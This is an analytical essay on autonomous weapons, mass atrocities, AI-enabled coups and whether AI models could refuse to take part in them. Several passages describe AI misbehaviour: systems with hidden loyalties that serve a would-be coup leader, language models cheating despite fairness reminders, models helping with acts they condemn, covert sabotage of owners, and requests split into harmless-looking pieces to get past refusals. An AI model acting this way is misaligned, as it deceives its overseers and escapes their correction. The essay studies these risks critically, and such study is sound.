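The American roboticist Ronald Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". He argued that a robot does not have to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it had confirmed a target. It would feel no fear or desire for revenge. It could also avoid fitting new information to prior expectations, a habit that Arkin thinks led the crew of the *Vincennes* to shoot down an airliner. He added that soldiers might behave better alongside a robot that could report their crimes.

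Arkin did not claim that such robots existed. His laboratory had tested a prototype only in simulation, and he supported a moratorium on these weapons until they met international standards. He thought there might be a moral duty to use them if they eventually protected civilians better than soldiers do.

Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, collects evidence about how real soldiers and police officers behave. In one study, 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In another, anxious police officers shot almost one surrendering suspect in five, nearly double the rate for calmer officers. Teaching people about their own biases hardly helps. Heller also cites an estimate that misidentification, which compassion cannot prevent, caused 70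 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. Heller would therefore have people certify a weapon in advance, when they have time to think, rather than approve each shot under pressure.

This evidence concerns mistakes and outbursts in combat. Most perpetrators of the century's mass killings were following orders and were seldom in danger. The policemen in Józefów were not under fire, and the troika in Omsk worked in an office. Arkin's own list of the causes of war crimes includes unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure for a high body count, and a weapon without fear or anger would fix none of these. A weapon that obeys orders more reliably than a soldier makes civilians safer only if the people giving the orders want them to be safe.

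Heller replies that designers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identified as a civilian, whatever its commander ordered, whereas soldiers seem "far more likely to carry out illegal orders than disobey them". In Arkin's design, nobody could change the basic rules without a special permission that requires two keys. This might well stop a rogue officer, but not a government that had decided on mass murder, because the government would choose who held both keys. The government could also keep the rule but change who counted as a civilian, as Rwanda's leaders did by treating Tutsi civilians as the enemy.

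Heller is most persuaded by a different objection, that democratic governments may start wars more readily if fewer people die in them. Heller adds that most new weapons of the past century have had this effect, so the objection is really to modern warfare. The objection resembles Russell's argument that the SS killed more people once killing became easier for its men. It is just as hard to test, because governments have many reasons for going to war.

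### Authorisation, routine and dehumanisation

Renic and Schwarz agree that rage and fear cause atrocities, but they think this explanation leaves out the atrocities that organisations commit without anyone losing their temper. They draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who in 1973 described three processes that weaken people's normal inhibitions against violence.

Authorisation means that someone with legitimate authority orders or tacitly approves the violence, so that people feel ordinary morality no longer applies. Major Trapp did this at Józefów when he told his men that the orders came from the highest authorities. Routinisation turns the violence into repeated tasks, so that people have fewer decisions to make and think about the details of the job instead of its meaning. Dehumanisation deprives the victims of their standing as people. Kelman believed it also affected the perpetrators,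 who stopped seeing themselves as people who make choices.

Renic and Schwarz expect autonomous weapons to strengthen authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Operators tend to defer to a system they do not fully understand, which gives the machine a kind of authority. Designers, programmers and supervisors each do part of the work, and none of it feels like killing. The software identifies a person by matching data to a pattern and calculating the probability that he belongs to a category.

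Renic and Schwarz find precedents in earlier wars. In Vietnam, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, measured progress by the number of enemy dead, and soldiers counted almost any Vietnamese person as a potential enemy. Barack Obama said of the American drone programme that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy", and that he had to impose reforms. Renic and Schwarz see a resemblance to genocide in the process of killing with autonomous weapons, though they do not regard these weapons as morally equivalent to it.

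Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, goes further, using Kelman to argue that killing by these weapons is no different from the murders of the Nazi bureaucracy. This overstates the similarity, because Eichmann's staff looked for more victims and schemed to prevent exemptions. Güneysu does imagine a weapon that rewrites its own program and kills schoolchildren before they are old enough for military service. But someone has already given that weapon a quota of people to kill, so that person is partly at fault.

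Güneysu's idea of moral deskilling is more useful. Soldiers learn restraint partly by practising it, so an army that leaves decisions about killing to machines may gradually lose the people who know how to make them. If so, a government could not restore human judgement just by switching the machines off. Workers in other trades have lost skills after automation, but a loss of moral judgement among soldiers is much harder to measure.

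Kelman's theory explains how people overcome their inhibitions, which machines don't have. It therefore fits best where people still take part in the killing, as did the Israeli officer who said he approved each name on Lavender's list in about 20 seconds. Even in such cases, the evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Caspar and colleagues, people did not order more shocks when a robot delivered them. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that many drone operators have found their work intimate and distressing, and that the dehumanisation came mainly from the people who set policy.

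A more awkward reply is that if organisations had already suppressed people's consciences so thoroughly, machines would have little left to remove. They would then change little except the efficiency of the killing. Renic and Schwarz answer that people constantly fall short of moral standards, but an autonomous weapon lacks even the capacity to meet them. The two sides then disagree about how much that capacity is worth when people so rarely use it.

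### The freedom not to shoot

In *Programmed to Obey* (2025), the law professors Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will obey the laws of war at least as well as soldiers do. They still object to the weapons, because those laws permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never oblige them to. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but did not, partly because "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'" but a fellow creature.

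A weapon that attacks every lawful target would eliminate such moments. Shany and Shereshevsky fear that wars would then become more destructive without anyone breaking the law, since armies have never killed everyone they were entitled to kill. They also connect the choice to human dignity. People, they argue, need to believe that their lives are not predetermined, and this belief assures them that they are "not mere cogs in a machine". For these reasons they want a person to be able to intervene in each decision to attack.

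Heller is unimpressed by stories like Orwell's. At Anzio in Italy, during the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German enjoying the spring weather and scared him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant complained that the German would now tell his friends where the British trenches were. A soldier who survives through mercy may go on to kill others, and an army that showed mercy often enough would lose the war. Most modern killing also happens at a distance, where soldiers can't see the kind of detail that stopped Orwell from shooting. Heller adds that about 90 per cent of American soldiers in Vietnam fired at the enemy in combat, but that figure is a poor measure of mercy because the others may have been frightened or had no clear target.

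People can also use the freedom to depart from orders to kill. The guards on the Helmbrechts march and Eichmann in Hungary both used it against Jews whom their superiors were willing to spare. The possibility of mercy also did little for the victims of mass killing, such as the veteran at Józefów who begged a policeman for his life and was still shot.

Shany and Shereshevsky could accept all this, because they value the choice for its own sake and do not claim that it saves a particular number of lives. They concede that a weapon might still be justified if it greatly reduced suffering. They also accept that their argument would be weaker against a weapon built to show restraint as people sometimes do, though they see little sign that governments plan to make one.

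This second concession raises the question of why the choice to kill or spare matters. A designer could make a weapon spare one lawful target in ten at random. No target's death would then be certain, and more soldiers might survive than human mercy would have saved. Anyone who still objects must care about who makes the choice, not only about whether the victim has a chance. That concern seems reasonable, but it is about dignity, and it gives a potential victim little reason to expect to be safer with a human attacker.

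Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference between autonomous weapons and software like Lavender or Maven, because a person can still reject the software's recommendation. That difference is small in practice if the person has only 20 seconds to decide and a superior shouting for more targets.

### A ruler who needs fewer people

The human check depends on a ruler needing many people to carry out the killing. It can disappear even if one person at a console approves every attack, which could satisfy a demand for human control. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned of this danger in *Losing Humanity*, a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. A dictator who orders soldiers to attack their own people has to worry that they will turn on him. With machines he would not have that worry, and civilians would lose one of the checks on killing that do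 not depend on law.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, extend the argument from soldiers to officials. They consider future AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and cyberattack. Even dictators now depend on others, they write, because they need soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern. A head of state, a general or the head of an AI company could replace these people with systems loyal only to him. Someone could also build secret loyalties into systems that appeared to serve the state until the coup, or a few officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves.

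The strongest reply is that this check may not be worth much, because it hardly ever worked. Most people did what the organisers wanted, and the organisers easily replaced most of those who refused.

But how often people refused is a poor guide to how much refusal could matter. Even rare refusals can stop an operation if the organiser cannot replace the people who refuse, as the calculation for a chain of ten participants showed. A count of refusals also leaves out cases like Denmark, where the Germans avoided some measures because they expected officials to refuse.

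A coup is also easier to obstruct than a massacre. Its leaders need particular army units and ministries to obey them within hours or days, before opponents can organise, and each officer watches what the others do. In March 1920 a coup in Berlin collapsed within days because workers went on strike and many civil servants refused the new government's orders. A police battalion that fails to finish a massacre can usually return the next day with other men. The ease of replacing policemen in past massacres is therefore weak evidence about the coups that worry Davidson and colleagues. But a ruler who had used machines to seize power could later use them against a minority, and by then nobody might be able to stop him.

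A harder objection is that armies have overthrown many elected governments, and officials can sabotage lawful policies as well as murderous ones. Machines that reliably obeyed an elected government would protect it from its own generals, but they would also obey it if it turned on its citizens. Whether a country is safer with them depends on which danger is more likely, and its leaders can change long after it has bought the machines.

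### Could a machine refuse?

A machine that could refuse orders might preserve some of the check that human soldiers and officials provide. Anthropic has tried to give its model Claude this ability. In a January 2026 text, the company compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should likewise refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself" (quoted in Gilad Abiri, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, 2026).

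A model given such an instruction may not follow it. In Köbis and colleagues' dice game, three of the four language models still mostly cheated after a general reminder about fairness. A model might also condemn an act when asked about it and then help with it anyway, as Otto Hunsche did in Eichmann's office. Its answers about right and wrong are therefore weak evidence of how it will act.

A machine could also obstruct its owners in secret, as the French statistician René Carmille did by never delivering the lists of Jews. Carmille's secrecy was justified because the people he deceived would have used the lists to make arrests. But if a machine hides its refusals, its owners cannot correct it when it is wrong, and nobody can rely on it to obstruct only the right people. If it refuses openly, people can examine and challenge its reasons, but a murderous government also learns that it needs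 to replace the machine.

Even a model that reliably refused to help with mass killing would have to recognise it. A government could ask one copy of a model to merge two registers of addresses, another to plan bus routes and a third to write a letter telling people what to pack. None of these requests looks like murder. Anthropic warns in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that users may split a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, and admits that Claude usually cannot check who is giving it instructions.

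Human clerks faced the same difficulty, but they could talk to each other. Hans Prause learned about the extermination in a railway canteen, and the typist Elisabeth Marx worked it out from lists of deaths. A model might also work it out from a revealing document. But copies working on separate tasks will not share information unless somebody designs them to, and a government planning mass murder would have strong reason not to design them that way.

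Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine all the people who might plausibly send a message and choose the best response to the whole group, so that its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". This works well for a question about household chemicals, which most people ask out of curiosity or for safety. It works less well against a government, which can make its request look exactly like an ordinary administrative task, because if Claude's policy were to help with such tasks, it would help every official who sent one.

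Anthropic also tells Claude to consider how much difference its help would make, for example when the information is freely available elsewhere. One of the policemen at Józefów reasoned similarly when he decided that the Jews would die whether or not he shot them. For the worst cases, the company instead sets absolute limits that no user can switch off, such as a ban on helping to create biological weapons. These limits are harder to argue around, but they work only if the model detects that it has reached one.

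### Who would control the refusal?

A soldier's conscience comes from sources such as his family, religion and friends, and his government can change it only slowly. The company that trains a model can change the model's behaviour much faster, and in every copy. Telling Claude to refuse Anthropic's own illegitimate requests therefore offers limited protection against Anthropic, which could train a successor without that instruction, and no protection against a government that trains its own model.

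Abiri points out that Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and has some specialised models that do not fully fit it. The company told *Time* that models for the American military would not necessarily be trained on the constitution. So the comparison with a soldier may not apply to the models that soldiers use.

A dispute in 2026 showed how much depends on the company. In February, the US Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 4 March the department designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026). Abiri writes that no American company had received this label before, and that Anthropic sued. The company based its refusal on its contract, and the constitution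 played no part.

The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic said that its technology was not yet ready to power weapons without people making the decisions, an objection that could disappear as the technology improves, whereas Shany and Shereshevsky's would remain. Anthropic also did not object to all work on targets, and the military went on using Claude in the war on Iran, partly because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. *In Claude We Trust* (Shany, 2026) treats both the dispute and Claude's reported use in targeting as tests of the company's ethical commitments. A refusal matters most when the supplier is hard to replace quickly, as Anthropic would have been if it had wanted to stop the targeting work.

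Abiri gives the company credit for resisting but does not think such questions should depend on the courage of one chief executive. Abiri would rather let the public help write the principles for AI models. Anthropic tried something similar in 2023, when it asked roughly a thousand Americans to contribute. Their principles overlapped with the company's by about half, and a model trained on them showed less bias and did equally well on tests of language and reasoning.

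Public participation would make the principles more legitimate, but it might not protect an unpopular minority, since a majority that supported persecution could also write the principles. In Bulgaria, politicians and church leaders defended Jewish citizens but did not save Jews in the occupied territories.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers check their AI systems for secret loyalties. They also propose dividing control, with developers sharing their most capable systems with several groups and governments buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether more suppliers help depends on how a government uses them. Suppose there are four suppliers, and each one's model has an independent 0.5 probability of helping with a coup. If the plotters need help from only one model, the probability that they get it is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 0.94. If each supplier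 runs a different essential system and the plotters need all four, the probability falls to 0.5^4, or about 0.06.

More suppliers therefore make a coup easier if the plotters can switch between them, and harder if they cannot. The calculation also holds only if the models behave independently, and they may not if companies train them in similar ways. A state that divides its essential systems this way also gives each supplier the power to obstruct a lawful government.

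### Talks on human control

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years but have not agreed on binding limits. In November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban, the American military issued a directive restricting some of these weapons. In 2016 the parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons set up a group of government experts. Three years later the parties adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles that refer only vaguely to human control. Seventy states, including the United States and Britain, issued a joint statement in October 2022 but disagreed about what meaningful human control requires.

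No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force. The expert group works by consensus, and in 2025 Shany and Shereshevsky thought it was unlikely to agree on a new treaty. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted 166 to 3 in December 2024 to hold further consultations.

The United States and China made a narrower commitment in Lima in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

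This commitment could make an accidental nuclear war less likely. But extending it to every weapon would do little to preserve the human check. It would still allow an officer to approve a name every 20 seconds, or a president to give one order to a thousand machines, because a human is involved in both decisions.

The UN convention also applies only to armed conflict, including civil war. Stalin's terror took place in peacetime, so a treaty under the convention would not have covered it. Even if it had, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have prevented Ezhov from using software to compile arrest lists or sort the troikas' files, as long as his men did the shooting.
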